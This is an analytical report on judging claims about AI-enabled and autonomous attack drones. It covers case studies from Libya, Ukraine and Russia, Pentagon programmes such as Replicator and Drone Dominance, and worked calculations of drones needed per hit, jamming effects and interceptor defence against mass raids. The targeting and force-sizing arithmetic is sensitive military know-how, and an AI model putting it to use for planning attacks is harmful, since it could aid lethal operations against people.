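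The same 200 flights support a gain of about twofold to more than sixfold. Hits per launch are the safest measure, because nobody has to decide when an attack began. Commanders also need this number to plan how many drones to use. At 45 percent, an army needs about 2.2 drones for each hit, and at 12 percent it needs more than eight.

A drone can also hit a target without destroying it. Drone makers named VGI-9 as one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. According to CSIS, it reliably brings a drone to a tank but doesn't guarantee a strike on the tank's weak spot, so the tank may be damaged but repairable. The rate of "destroyed targets" will therefore be lower than the rate of hits, and many announcements don't make clear which they mean.

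### The rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent

The CSIS figure for autonomous navigation, a rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent, is the most worth testing this way. CSIS writes that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct. That could mean that each of them had worked out a rate separately, or that they had only confirmed a number already in circulation. Some interviewees worked for companies that sell the technology.

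The comparison is between FPV drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target and drones that lock on after the pilot has confirmed the target. Front-line operators told CSIS that piloted drones succeed on 10 to 15 percent of most missions, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent. A 75 percent success rate would therefore be at least a fivefold improvement for an average crew, but only a 1.5- to 2.5-fold improvement for a very good one. An army that already has excellent pilots would gain far less than the headline suggests.

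CSIS doesn't define an attempt. The low figure refers to missions, which sounds like launches. If the high figure of 70–80 percent also refers to launches, then no more than 20 to 30 drones in 100 can fail for any reason, including gunfire, weather, broken parts and jamming before the pilot has found a target. That is hard to believe of cheap drones. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, and that cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. More likely the high figure refers to drones that got close enough to lock on. If 40 percent of drones were lost before that point, as in the example above, the rate per launch would be about 45 percent, which is still three times the 15 percent of an ordinary piloted drone.

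How well a terminal guidance module performs can also depend on where the jammers are. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. Terminal guidance is well suited to these, since the drone can lock on from outside the jammed area. But in the summer of 2024 the chief executive of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was jamming along the front line instead, so crews lost contact soon after launch, before they could lock on to anything.

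Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the guidance-module maker The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent a figure similar to the CSIS number. He said the company's products had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, and called these results preliminary. This may not be independent confirmation, because Azhnyuk was among the people CSIS interviewed. One brigade is also a small and probably favourable sample. A unit that volunteers to try new equipment is likely to be keener and better trained than most, and its crews may save the new drones for large vehicles in good light.

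Terminal guidance very probably multiplies the hits of average crews, but a planner should treat a hit rate of 70–80 percent as a ceiling for drones that get close to a suitable target. Dividing the number of targets by 0.75 would therefore give too few drones.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim of autonomous killing comes from Libya, where the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. A panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo wrote in a report to the UN Security Council (2021) that drones hunted down supply convoys and fleeing troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The panel said that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire,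 forget and find' capability".

The panel's wording is much weaker than the press reports, which described this as the first time a robot had hunted a human being. The panel wrote that the convoys and troops were attacked by remotely piloted combat drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, so it didn't attribute any particular attack to the Kargu-2. It described how the weapons had been programmed but not what any of them did on a given day. A drone with terminal guidance also attacks without a data link once its pilot has marked a target, so only the word "find" implies that the Kargu-2 searched for targets itself.

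The panel didn't report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, either. Its next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but in reference to the Pantsir air defence systems protecting Haftar's troops. The ICRC teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* contains an account that describes the casualties as losses among Haftar's forces in general, but it also notes that the panel never said outright that autonomous weapons had killed people.

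The panel cited no source for its sentence on how the drones were programmed. Its task was to establish who had broken the embargo, and its list of violations includes Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2, identified on 27 May 2020. The transfer was a violation regardless of which mode the drones flew in.

Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). They said the drone has both a manual and an autonomous mode but denied that it had been allowed to select and hit targets by itself. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, also denied this and spoke of an operator pressing a button. Both had obvious reasons to deny it, so their denials don't settle the matter. Witnesses could not have settled it either, because "an autonomous drone looks just like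 a non-autonomous one", as UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. The evidence supports the weapon's presence in Libya and its autonomous mode, but it remains unknown whether anyone switched that mode on there.

### The Lancet and its "target locked" box

Observers can learn only a limited amount from video of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition. In autumn 2023, Russian accounts began posting recordings of Lancet operators' screens. Many showed a box following the target and the message "target locked". Russia had advertised the Lancet-3 as able to identify and attack targets by itself, and press reports treated the box as a sign of an AI revolution.

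Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reviewed the evidence in early 2024. Some kind of recognition software must have drawn the box around the target, but a viewer cannot tell whether it steered the drone or only highlighted the target for the pilot. Even if it did steer the drone, that would be terminal guidance, which is much less than Russia had advertised.

In February 2024, the journalist David Hambling noticed that the box was missing from all the Lancet videos of the previous two weeks or so, and concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense consulted three experts, who found this plausible or probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, added that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that there could be any. His caution seems right, since two weeks is a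 short time and Russia may just have changed what the screen displays.

Armies choose which recordings to release and prefer their successes, so even a hundred videos of hits are almost no help in estimating the hit rate. A video of a failure from January 2024 is more informative. In it, a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. This shows that the lock could fail, but not how often it did.

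### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

On 10 June 2026, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that his side had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024, in what he called "Terminator mode". He said nobody picked their targets and they were meant to kill anything they found in the area. This was a stronger claim than anyone had made about Libya. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video.

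Nobody could watch the attack, so people flew piloted drones over the area afterwards. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. The claim that the ten drones killed the soldiers is therefore an inference. Chasiv Yar was among the most heavily contested towns on the front, and artillery, mines and other drones also killed soldiers and wrecked trucks there. To connect the bodies with the ten drones, an investigator would need at least a recording of the same ground from shortly before the launch, and the published accounts mention none.

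Even if the drones did cause all the damage, the ten of them hit only three known targets, and nobody knows what the others hit or whether they found anything. The test does not support Kokhanovskyy's claim that "we know everything will be dead," because nobody could see what had been there.

One reason to believe him is that the story embarrassed his own government, since Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The government has not confirmed the story. However, Small Wars Journal reports that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he has reasons to promote it.

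Retellings soon dropped this uncertainty. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, called the test "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. Every version goes back to one man's account, so an analyst who collects five articles about the test still has only one source and should look for the original interview before counting anything as confirmed.

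In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, pointed out that drones without a data link leave no operator logs or video feed, so outsiders can hardly check whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. The army that launched the drones may not know much more.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Wreckage can fill some of that gap. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. The evidence about its software is far better than in the Libyan or Terminator cases. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that investigators found no antennas on the drones Russia was testing over the city, but did find a small Nvidia computer.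 The computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain pictures stored for navigation and the code listing the objects, such as propane tanks, that the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

This evidence varies in strength. The Nvidia computer alone proves little, because reconnaissance drones that leave every attack to people carry the same model. The missing antennas rule out radio control, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need antennas either. Only the list of target types points to software choosing a target, and the public depends on Ukrainian officials for that evidence. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

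"Fully autonomous" is a generous description of the drone in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). People sent it to a particular gas station, where the software was to pick the exact point of impact. If the target was the gas station, an operator had selected it, and the weapon was arguably semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the target was whichever propane tank the drone recognised on arrival, the weapon was autonomous. The article reports experts' view that these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, but the software did not choose the victims. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so it would be a miss in a count of hits.

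The same investigation bears indirectly on the Terminator story. Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths. His admission makes it easier to believe that Ukraine ran such a test in 2024, but it doesn't add to the evidence that the test killed two soldiers.

### Who gains from the word "AI"

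Companies have money at stake in these descriptions. Ukraine's drone AI comes largely from private firms that need orders and investors, and in January 2025 President Zelensky asked foreign partners to invest more in drone production. Russian firms compete for state money. The Kremlin reportedly gave 407 aircraft companies 243 billion roubles, about three billion dollars, in 2023 and 2024. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" and that the weapons do much less than promised, most noticeably when the claim is about autonomy.

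Makers can also have a reason to understate autonomy. The same company may want buyers to believe that its drone operates autonomously, and lawyers and journalists to believe that a person always authorizes each strike. STM had reason to stress human control after the panel's report on Libya. A maker's brochures and denials both need checking against evidence the maker doesn't control, such as wreckage, a buyer's contract terms or the instructions that crews receive in training.

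Ordinary language adds to the exaggeration. CSIS uses the phrase "a fully autonomous strike" for an attack in which VGI-9 steers the last stretch to a point the pilot has chosen. A sales brochure could quote that phrase accurately and still mislead almost all readers about the pilot's role.

### From "not here yet" to 10,000 Hornets

Sceptical assessments can also become outdated. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Both had focused on fibre-optic drones, which factories could mass-produce straight away. As an exception, the institute cited reports from Ukrainian specialists that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that found and selected targets without an operator's approval. The specialists had examined the drones, but the institute still regarded these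 flights as tests.

The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that terminal guidance normally did work on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances. The change came in those drones. By January 2026, front-line units were increasingly using drones that could finish an attack without a human, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. It describes the fixed-wing drones hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly from the spring onwards.

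The largest number comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), which the defence publisher Janes published in September. It reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded under another name.

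The number is plausible. It works out at about 110 launches a day, or 40,000 a year, and Axe writes that Ukrainian industry builds tens of thousands of middle strike drones annually. It also marks a change of scale from the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all types that Ukraine began buying in 2024. The institute's verdict of June 2025 is now out of date.

But the count comes from one unnamed defence source and covers only drones used. Rozouvan gives no number of hits, targets destroyed or Hornets shot down. If 10 percent hit something, Ukraine scored 1,000 hits in three months, and if 70 percent did, it scored 7,000. The count is consistent with either. "Most" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. The source also spoke of strikes inside Russia, while Axe describes middle strike drones attacking convoys behind the front, so the total number of Hornets used may be higher, unless the source was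 using "Russia" loosely.

There is also no published information on whether operators approved the individual vehicles the Hornet hit. Janes's reference work describes an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The Russian state agency Tass provides some corroboration, though it concerns navigation. It quoted a security source on the same day as saying that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators still actively control the share sent against high-value targets.

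## Checking claims about trials, numbers and delivery

Many capability claims concern weapons that have not yet been used in combat. For example, a defence ministry may announce that it will field thousands of autonomous drones by a certain date, or that a new model has won a competition. Analysts have no wreckage to examine or front-line crews to interview, but they can check how far a weapon has got from the records every programme produces, such as contracts, trial results, delivery counts and budget requests.

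### Five stages from prototype to trained unit

A prototype shows that engineers can build the weapon. In a trial, people who ideally don't work for the maker test it under stated conditions. An order commits money to a certain number of weapons, and on delivery the army receives them. Only trained units could use the weapon if war broke out next week, because they have crews who can fly it, supplies of batteries and spare parts, and a plan for using it in combat.

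The number of drones usually shrinks from stage to stage. A ministry that plans for 10,000 drones might sign contracts for 4,000, receive 1,500 and have crews for 300, and a headline could report any of these figures as the size of the ministry's drone force.

Fast progress through the early stages is weak evidence of how the later ones will go. The U.S. Navy gave Northrop Grumman a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it flew a year later. According to Steckler, the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. The American LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, went much faster. SpektreWorks, the small company that makes it, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. The U.S. military had sent a squadron of the drones to the Middle East by December 2025, and they were flying in combat less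 than a year after the contract.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative, the Pentagon's best-known promise to field autonomous weapons in large numbers. It was to deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. She announced the initiative before anyone had chosen the weapons.

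Replicator had no budget line of its own. The armed services were to buy the weapons with about $1 billion over two years from existing or planned budgets. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, coordinated the work. Hicks approved the first group of weapons in December 2023, and deliveries began in spring 2024. When she left office in January 2025, she said the initiative was on track.

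By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of Replicator drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* quotes T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase at DIU until early that summer, as saying that his team had supplied hundreds of drones and that thousands more were on contract. Replicator had therefore met its target only if drones on order are counted. Steckler adds that most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

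In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. Because he said "toward", the statement would be true even if only a few hundred had been delivered, so it hid the delivery shortfall without being false.

In *Move Fast and Scale*, their 2026 insiders' history, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, concede that they cannot say whether industry met the goal on time, but they think it may have done so since. That is plausible, given the thousands on contract, but the promise was to meet the goal by a set date.

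### Why Replicator fell short

Explanations differ. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was to blame. Because the money came through the armed services, the services insisted on their usual contracts, and the drones were chosen by a committee of the services whose officers may have lacked the technical expertise to do so. One office then managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition. Hicks and Sherman point to Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

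The most critical account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. It reports that some of the systems the Pentagon selected were unfinished or existed only as a concept at the time. Others proved unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. The software problem matters most for claims about autonomy, because such software would have let a few people direct thousands of drones.

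All of these causes probably played a part. The maturity of the chosen systems is the easiest to check in advance, because a buyer can ask whether each one has been flown yet.

Secrecy made Replicator harder to check. Hicks and Sherman explain that they publicised the goal and the timetable to impress China and spur industry, but withheld most details about the weapons to keep China from using the information. Members of Congress complained that they could not get information either. The Congressional Research Service, which advises them, warned that the lack of information, even in classified form, could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed the initiative properly.

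### The case for Replicator

Replicator's defenders argue that it should be judged by how it changed military buying. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and an armed service each confirm in turn that the military needs a weapon, and the steps up to selecting one can take a year or two. Hicks's team put all three on one secure call and had its first list of weapons in under four months. More than 30 companies received awards, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. Hicks and Sherman estimate that a budget law of July 2025 put a further $4 billion to $8 billion into the same kinds of weapon.

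Hicks and Sherman are judging their own work, and their estimate is based on their reading of budget lines that do not mention Replicator. The war in Ukraine would have pushed Congress towards cheap drones anyway. Some evidence does support their view. In April 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for spending $5 billion a year on Replicator's approach, though a Democratic administration had started it. However, a team that picks weapons in four months has little time to find out which ones have not been built.

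### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. The group received about $226 million for the 2026 budget year, and the Trump administration then asked Congress for $54.6 billion for 2027.

A budget request comes before the first of the five stages, and this one is less certain than most. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), the administration put only $1 billion in the regular budget and requested the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. By September, a reconciliation bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass. DAWG could end up with less than 2 percent of the total request, which would still be about four times its 2026 funding.

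A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the sum covers training, maintenance and support for all unmanned efforts as well as purchases. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, declined to describe the weapons because all of them are classified. Marks did describe a special forces exercise in Alabama in which one group used six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills. Marks wants the force to settle on one or two.

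### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon has been far more open about Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy small one-way attack drones. Companies compete in four trials called Gauntlets, and the winners get orders. The orders are meant to grow and the price per drone to fall with each round.

Gauntlet 1 began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* lists 25 companies, while DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* lists 26. About 100 military operators flew the drones after two hours' training on each system. They had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several at once. They then had to hunt for targets in an urban area. The companies' own pilots flew in an optional test with live ammunition. Evaluators scored accuracy, set-up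 time and the time to find the target, and the operators rated how willing they were to take the drone into battle.

Trials with pilots who have had two hours of training are a sensible test of whether a drone is easy to use, but a poor guide to how fully trained crews would perform with it. Steckler reports that FPV pilots in Ukraine need roughly three months to become minimally effective. In Gauntlet 1, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres, and some of the failures may have been due to novice pilots rather than bad drones.

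The test conditions were also undemanding. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the organisers did not test night flying or resistance to jamming and other counter-drone measures. Autonomy Global writes that the urban scenarios ran by day and night. The War Department's June announcement, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, supports Inside Unmanned Systems on night flying, because it describes night operations as an expansion planned for the second round.

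Gauntlet 2 took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who reported 1,858 sorties by 23 drone models from 19 companies. All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The officials compared this with the 24 percent from Gauntlet 1, which makes the improvement look enormous.

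The comparison doesn't work, because the first figure is a count of individual drones and the second is a count of models. If each of the 11 models had sent ten drones and only two of each had arrived, officials could still have reported that all 11 made it, although 80 percent of the drones had failed. The field was also stronger, because a qualifying round in Michigan had tested 79 systems from 49 companies and presumably removed many of the weakest. The drones very likely did improve, since reaching 15 kilometres even once is harder than reaching 10. But the size of the improvement is unknown, and a drone that reaches 15 kilometres may still miss its target.

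It is also unclear how much jamming the drones faced. The programme promised "comprehensive" counter-drone measures for Gauntlet 2 in its spring documents, and officials later called it the most demanding test so far. Harper reported the results without describing the jamming or giving the number of drones lost to it. Without details of the jamming the organisers used, Gauntlet 2 is not proof that these drones work under it.

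### What a Gauntlet score says about autonomy

The Shrike 10 Fiber, from the British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner SkyFall, won Gauntlet 1, the Pentagon's showcase of modern drones, with 99.3 points to the runner-up's 87.5. A pilot steers it for the whole flight over a 20-kilometre fibre-optic cable.

The trial's results don't show that autonomy is useless. The total score combined mission performance, operators' ratings and the company's ability to produce in quantity, none of which measures what the software does by itself. Officials warned on the programme's website that the leaderboard "is not a statement about the best drones in the industry", and that a capable drone that is hard to fly could score below a simpler one. The trial was also a weak test of terminal guidance, because nobody jammed the drones and the long-distance target stood still.

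Organisers plan to test more advanced autonomy in Gauntlets 3 and 4, along with moving targets, jammed communications and navigation, and one operator controlling several drones. Until then, a high score is evidence that soldiers can quickly learn to hit a target with the drone. The War Department nevertheless wrote in June that the programme would field more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027. That may turn out to be true, but the first trial provided no evidence for it.

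Rankings also depend on the test. In Gauntlet 2, Skycutter came fourth in the long-distance category and missed the leaderboard for close-quarters fighting. Perennial Autonomy, the maker of the Hornet, came first at long distance.

### From orders to deliveries

The programme's public order tracker lets readers compare official statements with deliveries. Roblin (2026) made this comparison in August, more than five months after the first trial, in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The contracts had called for half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within about five.

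| What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drones the Pentagon intends to field by 2027 | More than 200,000 | War Department |
| Drones ordered after Gauntlet 1, according to officials in June | 30,000 | War Department |
| Drones ordered, according to the tracker on 25 August | 22,320 | Roblin |
| Drones delivered by 25 August | 13,440 | Roblin |
| Companies that had delivered their full order | 3 of 11 | Roblin |

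The companies had delivered 13,440 drones, which was 60 percent of the orders in the tracker and 45 percent of the number officials had given. Delivery counts can also include drones that the military has not accepted. The tracker listed every drone from three companies, including Skycutter, as "pending inspection", so the military had not formally accepted at least 2,000 of the delivered drones. Roblin notes that the cause could be faulty parts or just slow paperwork.

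Steckler reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, the 13,440 delivered drones would last a day and a half, and the 200,000 planned for 2027 about three weeks. The United States would not fight in the same way as Ukraine, but the comparison shows how quickly a large war could use up a large order.

Roblin attributes the delay to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with Chinese components, and too few factories elsewhere make motors, batteries, sensors and flight electronics in the necessary quantities. Ukraine and Russia, which build millions of drones a year, rely heavily on cheap Chinese parts. Programme officials knew about the shortage and designed the orders partly to attract new suppliers. If that works, deliveries could be faster in 2028 despite the delays in 2026.

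A factory's output of one version of a drone is weak evidence for its output of another. Skycutter told Axios, in *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), that SkyFall makes a drone every 23 seconds, or 123,000 a month. At that pace, SkyFall would build Skycutter's entire American order of at most 3,000 drones in less than a day, but Skycutter had not completed the order by late August. The claimed rate could still be accurate, because the Pentagon's version contains no Chinese parts.

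### Testing before soldiers depend on it

American law requires the military to test weapons in realistic combat conditions with typical users. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its central testing office and 80 percent to its budget. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could receive new tools that fail when they are most needed. The cuts also affect outsiders, who rely on independent testers for much of the evidence they use to check claims.

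Steckler doesn't think every drone needs years of trials. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and one Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that troops stop using a system when something goes wrong with it. This approach works for cheap drones with human pilots, because a bad one costs little and the pilot notices the fault. It works less well for a weapon that chooses its own targets, since its first serious fault may be an attack on the wrong target.

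Companies' products have failed in American tests. Responsible Statecraft describes a 2025 trial off California in which a software fault caused autonomous boats to collide, after which DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software. In Alaska the same summer, prototype drones failed to launch, missed their targets or crashed. Tests are meant to find faults, so a failure alone is not damning. A failure is more worrying when the maker cannot show that it fixed the fault and repeated the test, or when an army has already placed a large order. The Switchblade reached troops fairly quickly under Replicator, but Steckler writes that limited early testing had left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, where it underperformed.

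### Drones in soldiers' hands

Drones can sit in storage after delivery. Replicator came without new doctrine (guidance on how to fight with a weapon), so units had to work out how to use the drones they received. Troops also need to trust the software. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the U.S. Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, one warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

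U.S. military drone courses are short for now. The Army's course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps' courses last two to fifteen days. These may be enough to start with, but Ukrainian pilots need three months, so a soldier who has just finished one of these courses is probably not yet an effective pilot. Better autonomous drones should reduce the training needed, so a maker who claims that its software replaces pilot skill should be able to show novices hitting targets under jamming.

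An army's own reports of success can be the least reliable evidence at this stage. From 2015 the U.S. Army deployed Apache helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army stuck with the pairing for a decade. It named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea, and in 2024 it was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would end the programme. Steckler writes that officers who reported success won promotion and that junior leaders had few ways to report problems. Whether units took the drone with them when they deployed would have been better evidence than any of the papers.

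### Signs that a claim is running ahead of the programme

One common warning sign is a large total that combines unlike things. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) gives the breakdown: over 24,000 counter-drone systems, a label that can cover jammers and sensors as well as interceptors, about 1,300 one-way attack drones, and about 100 unmanned boats and submarines. Calling this a delivery of "25,000 autonomous systems" would be misleading, though the delivery is real and may protect many soldiers.

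Targets that differ between sources are another warning sign. The War Department's 200,000 drones are due by 2027, but Inside Unmanned Systems gives 2028 for the same number. According to DroneXL (2026), the figure given at a Senate hearing in March was 300,000 expected by next year. These differences may reflect different budgets or ways of counting, but they make it hard to tell whether a target has been missed.

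Readers can also check whether a new programme was announced before anyone accounted for the old one. The Pentagon moved from Replicator's plan for thousands of drones to DAWG's multibillion-dollar plans without a public count of what Replicator had delivered. In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A memo that Vincent obtained sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's "initial operational capability". The phrase refers here to the headquarters, so the command could meet that date without any additional drones reaching trained units. It still needs authorisation from Congress, and it had no commander when the memo went out.

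## Working out whether attack or defence gains

Once a claim has passed these checks, an analyst knows what the drones can do, their realistic hit rate and how many of them trained crews can fly. To judge whether this helps the attacker or the defender, the analyst still has to calculate how many drones a hit requires, how many get through when hundreds arrive at once, and what the exchange costs each side. These calculations are simple, and most mistakes come from using the wrong inputs.

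### How many drones a hit takes

If each of n drones independently hits with probability p, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An officer who wants to be 90 percent sure of hitting a vehicle increases n until this chance is at least 0.9.

| Hit rate per launch | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Drones for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
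| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 45% | 4 | 8 |
| 70% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |

The 45 percent per launch from the earlier worked example is a safer guess for terminal guidance than the rates in the bottom two rows, which advertisers prefer. On that guess, an average crew needs 4 drones per vehicle instead of 11 or more, so an army with 1,000 drones could attack 250 vehicles instead of about 90. That is a large gain, but only half of what the headline rate implies.

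Improvements in a drone's hit probability, p, matter most when p is low. An officer who wants a 90 percent chance of disabling a tank needs half as many drones if p rises from 10 to 20 percent, but the same number if it rises from 70 to 80 percent. If only half of all hits disable a tank, the officer has to halve p before calculating the number of drones.

### When drones fail together

The formula works only if drones fail independently of one another, and jamming makes them fail together. Suppose a jammer protects a target half of the time. While it is on, no drone gets through, and while it is off, each drone hits 40 percent of the time. The average hit rate is 20 percent, so the formula gives a 91 percent chance of at least one hit from 11 drones. If the drones arrive together, the real chance is just under 50 percent, because they all fail when the jammer is on. Sending a hundred more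 would not raise it above 50 percent.

When Russian troops lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, their drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*. If that refers to the hit rate, a unit that had needed 11 drones per target would have needed 14 to 19, and every other unit that relied on Starlink would have faced a similar increase at the same time.

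Terminal guidance removes one shared cause of failure, the loss of the control link in the last seconds of flight, but it adds others. A thousand drones with the same recognition software will all misread the same new decoy. Tsiporah Fried, a French defence specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (2025) that drones need updates every four to six weeks to keep ahead of jamming. A stockpile that has sat in a depot for a year may therefore fail together. Armies can protect themselves by mixing radio-controlled, fibre-optic and self-guiding drones, which fail for different reasons. A maker's trial is weak evidence about this risk if all the drones flew on one clear afternoon.

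### What a mass raid does to a defence

Suppose 500 one-way attack drones fly towards a city. The defenders have 400 interceptor drones, each of which destroys its target 80 percent of the time. They bring down 320 attackers. The other 180 get through, 80 because an interceptor missed and 100 because nobody shot at them.

With 600 interceptors, the defenders can send one at every attacker, which leaves 100 survivors. They send the spare 100 interceptors after those and destroy 80, so 20 get through. Increasing the number of interceptors by half has cut the number of attackers that get through to a ninth.

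This result depends on the defenders seeing which first shots missed. If they had to assign all 600 interceptors in advance, 400 attackers would face one interceptor and 100 would face two, and about 84 would get through. To get down to 20 without a second look, they would need two interceptors for every attacker, or 1,000 in all, which is 400 more than they need with good radar and quick reporting.

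A defence can also run out of crews or time while it still has interceptors. Suppose a raid of 500 drones takes 40 minutes to cross the defended area, and a crew needs ten minutes to launch an interceptor and fly it to a target. Each crew can make four attempts, so 100 crews can make 400. If 80% of attempts succeed, 180 drones reach the city. If software cuts the time per attempt to six minutes, the same crews can make 600 attempts, and at the same success rate 20 drones reach the city.

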